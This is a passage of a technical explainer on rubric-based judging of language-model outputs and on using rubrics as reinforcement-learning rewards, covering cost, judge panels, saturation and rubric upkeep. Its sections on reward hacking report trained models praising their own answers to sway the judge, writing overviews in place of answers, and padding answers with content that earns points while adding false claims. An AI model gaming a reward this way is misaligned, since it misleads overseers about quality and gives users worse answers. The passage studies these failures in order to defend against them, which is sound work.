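| A reference answer | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8× |

In this study, the rubric raised accuracy by nearly five points for about 30% more computation, one of the smallest increases in computation for any improvement in the table. Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that rubrics bring only a marginal improvement for more than eight times the computation, but that increase came from the seven worked examples, not the rubric. The reference answer also appears to need little extra computation, but the figure leaves out what a stronger model used to write it.

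The rubric's benefit depended on the task. It raised accuracy on safety from 84.2% to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for the reasoning judge. On the reasoning category, the rubric reached only 78.5%, while the reasoning judge reached 96.1%. Jayarao and colleagues say the rubric helped on safety because safety judgments follow a policy, which can be written into a rubric. A general rubric doesn't show which of two mathematical solutions is correct, so the judge has to work that out.

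This may also explain why reasoning helped much more here than on ProfBench, where it added from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to almost 5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many ProfBench criteria state the correct answer, so the expert has already done part of the judge's reasoning. The ProfBench judges were also much larger than a 4-billion-parameter model, so they had less room to improve.

Price can differ from computation, however. Reasoning more than quadrupled Gemini 2.5 Flash's bill because output tokens cost more than input tokens. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), even a 4-billion-parameter judge wrote a median of 3,319 reasoning tokens and took 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop. A model of the same size designed to return verdicts directly took 0.7 seconds, though it was less accurate on hard questions about correctness. At $10 per million output tokens, adding 3,319 tokens to each of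 the 5,000 calls in the earlier example would add $166 to a bill of $27.50.

In another study, by Rao and Callison-Burch, five worked examples for each criterion also raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human graders on college chemistry answers, from 78.0% to 80.7%. Such examples are the same for every output, so caching can make them much cheaper than the eightfold figure suggests, as long as they come before the output in the request.

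### Several judges and repeated runs

Three judges cost about three times as much as one, and the evidence that they are worth it is weak. Rao and Callison-Burch tested panels on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash alone exactly matched the reference label 60.4% of the time. Combining three or five Gemini runs raised this to 61.5% at best, while combining runs of GPT-5.4 nano lowered that model's accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A panel of Gemini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.1 8B matched the label 57.1% of the time, less often than Gemini alone, probably because the two weaker models could outvote it.

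Each set-up had only one run, so small differences may be chance. But the finding fits the small gain that Jayarao and colleagues got from combining runs. Another run won't correct a mistake that the judge tends to repeat. A panel of equally good judges from different companies might do better, since their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using extra judges only for uncertain verdicts. In the earlier example, sending one verdict in ten to a second judge would add $2.75, compared with $27.50 for sending them all.

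Extra money is usually better spent on generating new outputs for the tasks whose scores vary most, or on adding tasks, than on judging the same outputs again. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times as a judge, its agreement and bias changed by at most 0.2 points, so they ran the other judges once. Scores vary more when a model writes a new answer to the same prompt, and this variation is larger on some tasks than on others.

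### A small training run

Rao and Callison-Burch also used *Autorubric* to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. They took 402 prompts with complicated instructions and an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each, and kept 81 for validation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 50 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Judging cost about $12.

Five passes through the training data in 50 steps would imply 32 prompts per step. If so, the judge scored about 12,800 rollouts for roughly a tenth of a cent each. At the prices and token counts assumed in the earlier example, separate calls for that many rollouts would have cost about $520. A $12 bill isn't a safe assumption until a developer has measured the cost of a few training steps.

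The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. The best version, from step 25, scored 0.795 on the validation prompts, compared with 0.756 before training. That difference probably overstates the gain, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best of ten versions and to measure its improvement. When the original and trained models wrote new answers and GPT-5.4 mini judged them, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be due to chance.

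The run shows that rubric rewards can be affordable for a small project, but it is weak evidence that they improve a model. About half of the training fee was spent on steps after the best version, so a developer could have saved on judging by watching the validation scores and stopping much earlier. Scoring the 81 validation prompts every five steps took only about 810 extra verdict sets, or 6% of the number of rollouts.

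## Using rubrics as training rewards and revising them during the run

Several research teams have used rubric scores as rewards and report clear gains. But a model can learn to earn points without writing better answers, and a criterion stops being useful for training once every answer meets it. Developers therefore need to protect the rubric against exploitation, and some revise it during training.

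### What training on rubrics has gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on either medical or science prompts, about 20,000 of each, using rubrics that GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote from reference answers. As a baseline, they ran the same training with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. The resulting models scored up to 31% higher than the baseline on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative increases, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 24 to about 31.

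In another experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to rate answers during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Using a reference alone or a rubric alone gave about two thirds of the gain from using both. The model's rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' when the model could see a reference. However, GPT-4o mini supplied the training rewards and judged the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit this judge. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers.

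In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used everyday requests instead of expert questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote yes/no checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each request. The larger model then scored each answer 25 times on every checklist item, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where code could check an item exactly, they averaged the code's result with the larger model's average score.

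They kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item, then used direct preference optimisation to train the smaller model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This method needs no new rollouts during training. The table compares the results with those from the same training on other sources of preferences. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that code can check, such as a word limit, and InFoBench tests more open-ended instructions.

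| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Developers train a reward model on preferences so that it returns a score directly. The paper's title overstates the case against reward models, because one of them, ArmoRM, nearly matched the checklists on InFoBench, and another, Skywork, did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. The comparison that used the same judge with and without a checklist is more convincing. Training on the judge's preferences made the model slightly worse on both tests when the judge had no checklist, and better when it had one.

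Rubicon, which Huang, Zhuang and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), reversed the usual order of work. Its developers built a large bank of rubrics, then selected, rewrote or generated training prompts to match it. This order lets developers test the rubrics before collecting prompts, but the prompts may end up unlike the ones that users send. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that starts from the prompts and writes a rubric for each one. This method raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Rubicon also started from, from 60.7 to 65.4 on five benchmarks. The paper includes Rubicon as an outside comparison but notes that the two projects used different data, rewards and settings, so the comparison can't show whether a bank is better than a rubric for each prompt.

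### Why a reward needs more from a rubric

When a developer uses a rubric only to measure a model, nothing pushes the outputs towards the rubric's weaknesses. Emails that apologise for a late desk usually do so sensibly, so a criterion that checks only for an apology works well enough. Training, however, works like a search for text that earns points. With 20,000 prompts and 16 rollouts each, one pass through the data produces 320,000 answers. A phrase that fools the judge and appears in one answer in 1,000 is too rare to affect an evaluation, but it would appear 320 times in that pass. The algorithm makes the phrase slightly more likely each time, so it can become common during training.

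Such reward hacking can be crude. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a habit that Rubicon's developers found, in which the model praised its own answers. It might say that the following advice was the most relevant, and the judge would often accept the claim. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview can mention everything on a checklist and still be useless to the person who asked.

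### Judge errors and missing criteria

A model can earn undeserved points because the judge misapplies a criterion, or because the rubric has no criterion against what the model is doing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The judge supplying the rewards was either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the judge's verdicts.

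Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as met and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new passes that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new passes

| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

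Before training, false passes made up only 10.3% of GPT-4o mini's medical verdicts. The rates in the table are much higher because they cover only newly earned points, many of which the model earned through the judge's mistakes. A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy during training. The model trained with GPT-4o mini also declined on HealthBench, where it peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

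Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false passes by cause. In 36.0%, the output met only part of a criterion, such as apologising when the criterion required an apology and an offer of help. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the output only implied. In 29.4%, it accepted something too general or merely related, such as "next week" in place of 10 May. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges. Developers can prevent some of these errors by splitting criteria that combine several requirements and stating exactly what an output must contain.

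A better judge doesn't make up for missing criteria. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required a claim to be true or a fault to be absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation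 and that they ran each set-up once. They add that the panel consists of models, which may miss the same faults as the training judges. But judge models usually favour longer answers, so the panel's preference for the original model, despite its shorter answers, is more convincing.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a similar effect with different rubrics, which listed the key points an answer should cover. When they trained Qwen3-4B on these rubrics alone, its coverage of the key points rose from 0.459 to 0.546. Its answers also grew from an average of 16 factual sentences to 36, but the share with no unsupported sentence fell from 21.4% to 9.7%.

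Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In the small run by Rao and Callison-Burch, answers to the validation prompts became a third shorter. Their prompts contained many explicit instructions, so there may have been less to gain from adding material.

### Counter-measures and how well they work

Using a stronger judge has the best evidence. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, it reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. The developer can also repair the rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* does, and check criteria with code where possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to criteria that code can check and, for each remaining criterion, shows the judge only the material it needs, so any self-praise left out can't influence the verdict.

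The evidence for negative criteria is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write criteria against likely mistakes, but the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without them. They suggest that the model writing the criteria couldn't anticipate which mistakes would matter. Negative criteria seem more promising when the developer writes them after seeing what goes wrong. Viswanathan and colleagues responded to the overviews by adding one criterion, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. It required answers to address the request directly, in a suitable tone and without excessive or off-topic material. The final model did well, though this doesn't show how much the criterion contributed.

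A veto is a stricter form of negative criterion. In *CARE* (2026), the reward is

reward = ordinary rubric score × (1 if the output passes every anti-hacking criterion, otherwise 0)

With a veto on invented details, an email that gives the new date, apologises and invents a storm would score 0 instead of 0.30. A veto removes the incentive to use a known trick, but it also removes all credit for the rest of the answer and makes each of the judge's mistakes more harmful.

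Wang and colleagues compared several ways to combine rubrics with a check for unsupported claims. Their preferred reward was 0.5 × support + 0.4 × rubric coverage + 0.1 × preference, where support is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise. Preference is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of key points | Win rate in creative writing |
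|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 10.8% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 37.6% |
| Weighted sum of all three | 27.3% | 0.499 | 29.2% |

With the support reward alone, the model learned to write shorter answers, since they have fewer sentences that could be unsupported. The weighted sum improved all three measures. Wang and colleagues report that multiplying the rubric score by the support check, which amounts to a veto, had much the same drawbacks outside the training tasks as rewarding support alone.

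A veto therefore seems best for faults that are rare and easy to recognise. If 78.6% of answers have the fault, as they did here before training, all eight rollouts for a prompt will have it about 15% of the time (0.786⁸), assuming every prompt is equally hard. All eight will then score zero, and the model will learn nothing from that prompt.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step as another defence. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. A template that exploits particular criteria then earns rewards less reliably. But this method can't add a missing criterion, such as a penalty for padding.

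Even with these measures, a separate evaluation is still needed. The results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest comparing the new outputs with the original model's without a rubric, since this revealed a problem that better rubric scores had hidden. HealthBench did reveal the harm from the weak judge, but it is also a rubric, with 76.1% of its weight on criteria that check whether something is present, so it may reward much of the same padding.

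Mahmoud and colleagues also found another warning sign, which needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the prompt and had the model write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write that way without the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising until the end of the run, so it gave no sign of that peak.

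### Saturation

Because training compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt, a criterion has an effect only if some of them meet it and others don't. If each of eight rollouts independently meets a yes/no criterion with probability p, then

probability that all eight get the same verdict = p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Probability of meeting the criterion (p) | Probability that all eight get the same verdict |
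|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 92% |

At p = 0.95, the criterion provides no training signal on about two-thirds of prompts. Doubling the group from 8 to 16 rollouts lowers this to 44%, but doubles the number of outputs to generate and judge. The formula is symmetrical, so a criterion that only 5% of rollouts meet is equally uninformative, though it may become useful as the model improves.

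Saturation also makes the judge's mistakes more important. GRPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, calculates how strongly to favour each rollout as

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose all eight emails are perfect, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on the delivery date. That email scores 0.50 and the others score 1.00. Its advantage is −2.65, while each of the others gets +0.38. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if the mistake had lowered the score by only one point. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of correct dates will fail at least one of eight perfect emails 34% of the time. A saturated criterion can therefore harm training, since the only score differences it still produces may be errors.

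### Errors among the best outputs

Training moves a model towards the outputs that score highest, so errors among those outputs do the most harm. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for this point. The mathematics of training shows why. Shan and Shao give the usual objective as the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible solution makes the probability of each output proportional to

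original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that 99% of emails correctly score 0.70. The other 1% contain a trick that adds 0.30 to their score. If these emails also deserve 0.70, they get 1.00, and their share of all emails rises from 1% to 17%. If they deserve 0, they get 0.30, and their share falls to about 0.02%. The judge's error is the same size in both cases, but the trick becomes more common only when the emails containing it are otherwise as good as the rest. Halving β, which lets the model move further from where it started, raises the 17% to 80%. These shares are for the ideal solution, which real training moves toward but doesn't reach.

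A developer with limited time should therefore check the judge on the highest-scoring rollouts rather than a random sample, and look for criteria that separate good answers from excellent ones. Several methods try to find such criteria automatically as the model improves.

### Adding criteria from comparisons

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, revises the rubric every time a prompt comes up in training. It works as follows:

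1. The current model writes eight answers, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in eight pairs. For each pair, it lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. A further step removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
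4. The judge scores the current answers on the original criteria and the new ones together.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards an answer for stating that limewater turns milky. Two answers both state this, but one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues present the second addition as a strength that the rubric misses. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this addition would teach the model a mistake. A criterion drawn from a difference between two answers therefore needs to be checked before it is used.

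They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the criteria in the rubric and some missing ones. Then

distance between the true and actual training updates ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × total weight of the missing criteria

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the square root measures how sensitive that probability is to changes in the model. The bound follows because the missing criteria can change an answer's reward by at most their total weight. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound, but the formula doesn't include the new error introduced by adding a wrong criterion.

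Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics for 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 expert ones. Across fixed test rubrics and benchmarks including GPQA-Diamond, adding criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over using the human-written rubrics alone. Three passes through both sets of prompts required about 81,000 comparisons by o3-mini. The method also required generating extra answers and having the judge apply longer rubrics.

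Training DR Tulu, a model for writing research reports (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), also involves comparing the current answers to find new positive and negative criteria. The original criteria are kept, and the number of newer ones is limited by selecting those whose scores vary most within a group of answers. The variance is 0.25 if four of eight answers meet a criterion, 0.11 if seven do, and zero if all do. The developer pays for the model that proposes criteria and for scoring answers against every candidate criterion.

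This filter's weakness is that a criterion can have high variance without being useful. One so vague that the judge might as well toss a coin will tend to have close to the maximum variance. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted DR Tulu's method to video scripts, where it scored 70.4, compared with 72.0 for rubrics that never changed. That result is weak evidence about research reports, because *RARE* proposes a rival method and the test used a task that DR Tulu wasn't designed for.

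### Replacing saturated criteria

RARE changes a criterion only when all the current rollouts get full marks on it. A model then compares the rollouts and writes a replacement that covers a remaining difference in quality. The judge scores the same rollouts on the new criterion before the training update, so the method needs no extra rollouts. Every other criterion keeps its wording and scores, and the new criterion has the same maximum score as the one it replaces. If the new criterion passes some checks, it stays in the rubric for the next time the prompt comes up.

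For example, if all eight emails about the desk give the right date, RARE could replace that criterion with one that penalizes repeated apologies. With a small group, though, it can replace a criterion too early. If 80% of outputs meet a criterion, there is still a 17% chance that all eight rollouts will meet it.

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write scripts for three types of video, using 5,393 prompts. They compared fixed rubrics with revised ones on 596 other prompts and averaged the scores over four training runs.

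| Reward | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| With replacements that reward good qualities | 74.0 |
| With replacements that target flaws | 75.8 |
| Fixed shared rubric for each video type | 72.8 |
| Shared rubric with periodic revisions | 73.9 |

Replacements that targeted flaws did best, gaining 3.8 points over the fixed version. Negative criteria worked here but not for Gunjal and colleagues, possibly because the ones here described flaws that the current outputs actually had. The fixed shared rubrics slightly outperformed the fixed task-specific ones, probably because all the prompts asked for the same kind of work.

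The comparison is unusually careful because the 12 evaluation measures stayed the same when the rubrics changed. Tian and colleagues also tested the revisions to the shared rubric by continuing training from the same point with either the old or the new version. The new version led to higher scores for all three video types. The trained 4-billion-parameter model also outscored Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 67.4. But GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and their replacements and scored the final scripts, so the results may partly reflect what it tends to score highly. People who compared scripts without knowing their source also preferred the flaw-targeting version to the fixed one, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.4's scoring tendencies explain the whole gain.

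### Remembering earlier failures

The methods above rely mostly on current outputs, so they can repeat an old mistake. Suppose the model starts to praise its own emails, a new criterion stops it, and a later revision removes that criterion because every email now meets it. The praise may then return. The *AMARIS* system (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of earlier problems and revisions to prevent this.

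After each training step, one model analyses the rollouts for signs of reward hacking and weaknesses in the rubric. Another model summarises these analyses, searches the record for similar cases and decides whether to tighten the rubric against a fault, raise the standard where criteria are saturated, or leave the rubric unchanged. It can add, reword, reweight, merge, split or delete criteria. By default, AMARIS considers revising a shared rubric at every step, and a task-specific rubric whenever its prompt comes up again.

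Wu and colleagues used AMARIS to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with task-specific rubrics and compared it with a model trained on the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. The AMARIS model scored 41.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 36.0 on HealthBench, while the fixed-rubric model scored 37.6 and 31.2. AMARIS beat the best competing method by smaller margins of 2.8 and 3.0 points. A shared rubric did almost as well as task-specific ones, scoring 41.1 and 35.6. The reported margins of error come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. The model that analyses rollouts can also see extra material such as correct answers, which may account for some of the gain.

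AMARIS analyzes each rollout, which roughly doubles the number of judge calls. To save time, it revises the rubric in the background while training continues, so the rubric in use may be one version behind.

### Training the rubric writer as well

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that writes the answers. Both are versions of the same small model. At each step, they produce several rubrics and several answers, and the judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric earns a higher reward if it separates the answers, covers different aspects of quality, resembles a rubric prepared in advance, and helps the answer-writing model improve.

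Ding and colleagues report better results than with fixed rubrics or other ways of revising them, and some improvement even without a prepared rubric. Their approach avoids the expense of using a frontier model to write criteria, but it needs far more verdicts. The table shows the estimated extra calls for one training step with 100 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. With a fixed rubric and one judge call per rollout, the step needs 800 calls.

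| Method | Extra calls to judges and other outside models | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | 900 | 800 comparisons and 100 checks for duplicates |
| Tian and colleagues, one rubric per prompt | Up to 900 | 100 sets of replacements and 800 new scorings |
| Wu and colleagues, shared rubric | About 830 | 800 analyses, then summaries and one revision |
| Ding and colleagues, four rubrics per prompt | 6,800 | Scoring answers with each rubric, before and after revision |

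These are estimates based on the descriptions of the methods, not measurements. The calls also differ in length, so a developer should time a few steps before choosing a method.

### Whether criteria drift with the model

Shan and Shao warn that revising a rubric in response to the model it trains can create a feedback loop, in which criteria drawn from the model's outputs shape its next outputs. If all the emails omit an offer of help, comparing them will never produce a criterion for it. If the model that writes the criteria favors elaborate prose, each revision may reward it a little more. The training reward won't reveal the problem, because a score of 0.80 under this week's rubric doesn't mean the same as 0.80 under last week's.

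The usual response is to keep something fixed. OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu keep the original criteria, and EvoRubrics rewards similarity to a prepared rubric. OnlineRubrics can also use the original model in its comparisons, so gradual changes stay visible. RARE removes criteria, but Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely met the old requirements. AMARIS can also remove any criterion, but it checks its record of earlier problems before each revision.

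These safeguards help against losing the original rubric's criteria. They do less about faults that the original rubric also missed, and the original criteria can themselves reward padding. EvoRubrics reports improvement without a prepared rubric, which suggests that drift doesn't necessarily ruin a run, but the result doesn't show what would happen in a much longer one. The best protection is an evaluation that plays no part in the revisions, such as questions with known answers or blind comparisons by people.

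For most developers, a stronger judge and a well-tested fixed rubric should come before revising the rubric during training. They are simpler to manage, and without them a revision may just respond to the judge's mistakes. On the video scripts, training with fixed rubrics gained 8 to 9 points, while revising them added 1 to 4.

If a fixed rubric saturates, a cautious developer can revise it between training stages, by hand or with a model's help. They should record how often rollouts meet each criterion and act only when the rate stays above about 95% over many prompts or several visits to the same prompt. An expert can then read the highest-scoring outputs and add criteria for the flaws they share. It is safer to drop the old criteria from the reward but keep checking them on a sample of outputs than to delete them. If the model starts to fail one again, the developer can restore it to the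 reward.

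## Keeping an evaluation rubric current

A training rubric can change as the model improves, but an evaluation rubric has to stay the same for longer, because a developer can compare a score from January with one from June only if both mean the same thing. If nobody updates the rubric, however, it gradually stops measuring what matters. If the furniture company starts to refund delivery fees for late orders, its old rubric will give an email no credit for telling the customer about the refund.

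The table lists six causes of decay. Its intervals are rules of thumb, not research findings. A developer should shorten them where a wrong score could do harm.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Check | How often | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or professional standards change | Experts dispute verdicts that they used to accept | Compare each criterion with its source | When the source changes, and at least once a year | Rewrite the criterion |
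| Errors come to light | Several strong models fail the same criterion | An expert reads the outputs that failed | After testing each new strong model | Correct or delete the criterion |
| Models saturate the criteria | Nearly every output meets them, and models' scores converge | Pass rate of each criterion | After every evaluation | Add harder criteria or prompts |
| The judge changes | Scores of stored outputs move | Rescore a fixed set of outputs | Monthly, and before any planned change | Go back to the old judge, or rescore everything |
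| Users ask for different things | Complaints about outputs with high scores | Compare recent requests with the test prompts | Every three months | Add prompts and criteria |
| The rubric leaks into training data | Scores rise much more on public prompts than on private ones | Test both sets | With each new model | Replace the prompts |

### Wrong and outdated criteria

Recording the source of each criterion makes a rubric easier to update when standards change. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, derives its criteria from clinical guidelines and criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence. When a guideline changes, a developer who has recorded the sources can look up the criteria that depend on it instead of rereading the whole rubric.

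Without such links, someone has to find the evidence afterwards. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) did this for the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional. Of the 985 clinical criteria, guidelines supported 881 (89%), contradicted 28 and did not cover 67. For the other nine, the guideline itself reported a lack of evidence or consensus. Gemini 3 Flash made the comparisons, and the researchers checked its work by hand and allow for an error rate of up to 3%. The share of contradictions is also about 3%, so an expert should check each one before anyone changes the rubric. The count also doesn't show how many of the 28 were wrong from the start and how many became outdated later.

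Other faults emerge when people use a rubric for a new purpose. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench for Japan. Reviewers flagged 67 items, and about a third of them had problems that came from the original criteria, including duplicates, unfinished text and contradictions. In one case, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asked about screening. Two criteria, worth 7 points each, rewarded listing tests for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice, while others penalised straying from the question. A developer can look for such contradictions in the verdicts, because almost no output will satisfy both sets of criteria.

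The reviewers rewrote both criteria to reward relevant safety advice, such as explaining that someone with blood in their stool should see a doctor instead of getting screened. When they only doubted the evidence for a criterion, as with a penalty for advising cold treatment for leg cramps, they kept the criterion and added a note. This is sensible because every change to a rubric makes its scores harder to compare with older ones.

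Shared criteria are worth checking first. According to *When Rubrics Fail: Hallucinations Reveal Blind Spots in Medical AI Evaluation* (2026), HealthBench uses its 34 shared criteria 8,053 times in total, so correcting one affects about 237 conversations on average, compared with just one for a criterion that a physician wrote for a single conversation.

Benchmarks with fixed answers can also contain many faults after release. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited the answers to 1,047 medical calculation problems in MedCalc-Bench and flagged 279 of them (26.6%) as likely errors. Some used the wrong value from the patient's record. We can't use this figure to predict a rubric's error rate, because AI agents did the flagging and the audit covered answers rather than rubrics. But it suggests that developers should plan for corrections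 even after a careful release.

### Saturation and new requests

Saturation shows up first in the pass rates of individual criteria, then in the scores of whole models. In the clinical study of Hyperscribe, for example, the median score rose to 95%, which left little room to tell good notes apart. *CoReflect* (2026), a method for refining conversation rubrics, measures how well a rubric separates models by taking the standard deviation of their average scores. If four models average 92, 93, 94 and 95, the standard deviation is 1.3. If a harder version of the rubric gives them 70, 76, 82 and 88, the standard deviation is 7.7.

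A larger spread between models' scores isn't always an improvement, since a criterion that rewards length can also widen it. *CoReflect* therefore also checks how much each model's scores vary between conversations and whether the models rank in the same order on different sets of conversations. Neither check would reveal a consistent preference for long answers, so an expert still has to confirm that the top-ranked models are better.

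Sometimes harder criteria won't help, because the prompts are too easy. If every model writes a good email about a late desk, the developer could add a prompt about a desk that arrives late and damaged. The developer must then collect new outputs from every model.

New prompts should also reflect what users now ask. In *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Google Research built and revised a rubric for AI agents that answer personal health questions. A panel of experts, led by a physician, read 4,000 real queries. In repeated rounds, they looked for requirements of a good answer that the existing criteria couldn't check. The resulting tree has more than 100 yes/no criteria, each supported by medical literature or the experts.

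Zhang and colleagues describe each round as a search for the additions that minimise

(share of each query's requirements that no criterion can check, summed over all queries) + (number of new criteria)

Each new criterion adds 1 to the second term, so it is worth adding only if it lowers the first by more than 1. A criterion that checks a tenth of what matters in each query it applies to would lower the first term by 3 if it applied to 30 queries, but by only 0.5 if it applied to five. Taken literally, this rule would exclude a criterion about a rare emergency. However, the panel decided the final structure together, and a developer who uses the formula should allow the same kind of exception.

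A language model selects the criteria that apply to each query, so a new criterion about blood sugar needn't affect a question about sleep. But it does change the scores of answers to the queries it applies to. An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria scores 0.75. With a fifth criterion of the same weight, the same answer would score 0.80 if it meets the new criterion or 0.60 if it doesn't.

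Verdicts made with the finished rubric agreed well with those of a separate panel of six experts (kappa 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an older system based on general principles). But only one of the six was an experienced physician, and comparing the rubric with a different system doesn't show how much the revisions helped. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the selection step may leave out rare but safety-critical criteria, and that other populations, languages or care settings would need further rounds of expert work.

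### A new judge

A developer may replace the judge with a newer model because it seems better or because the provider withdraws the old one. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus as reviewers of research papers and found that they differed mainly because the newer one rated papers lower. A rule that flagged every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5. The two versions agreed much better about which papers were best. When each selected its top 30% by percentile instead of by raw rating, about 12 of their 17 choices matched.

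A new judge can also lose the ability to tell outputs apart. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and found that the new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. Of the proposals in the old judge's top 30%, 59% were no longer in the top 30% under the new judge. A developer can correct for a judge that is consistently 6 points too harsh by adding 6 points to its scores, but adjusting scores can't separate outputs that the judge scored the same.

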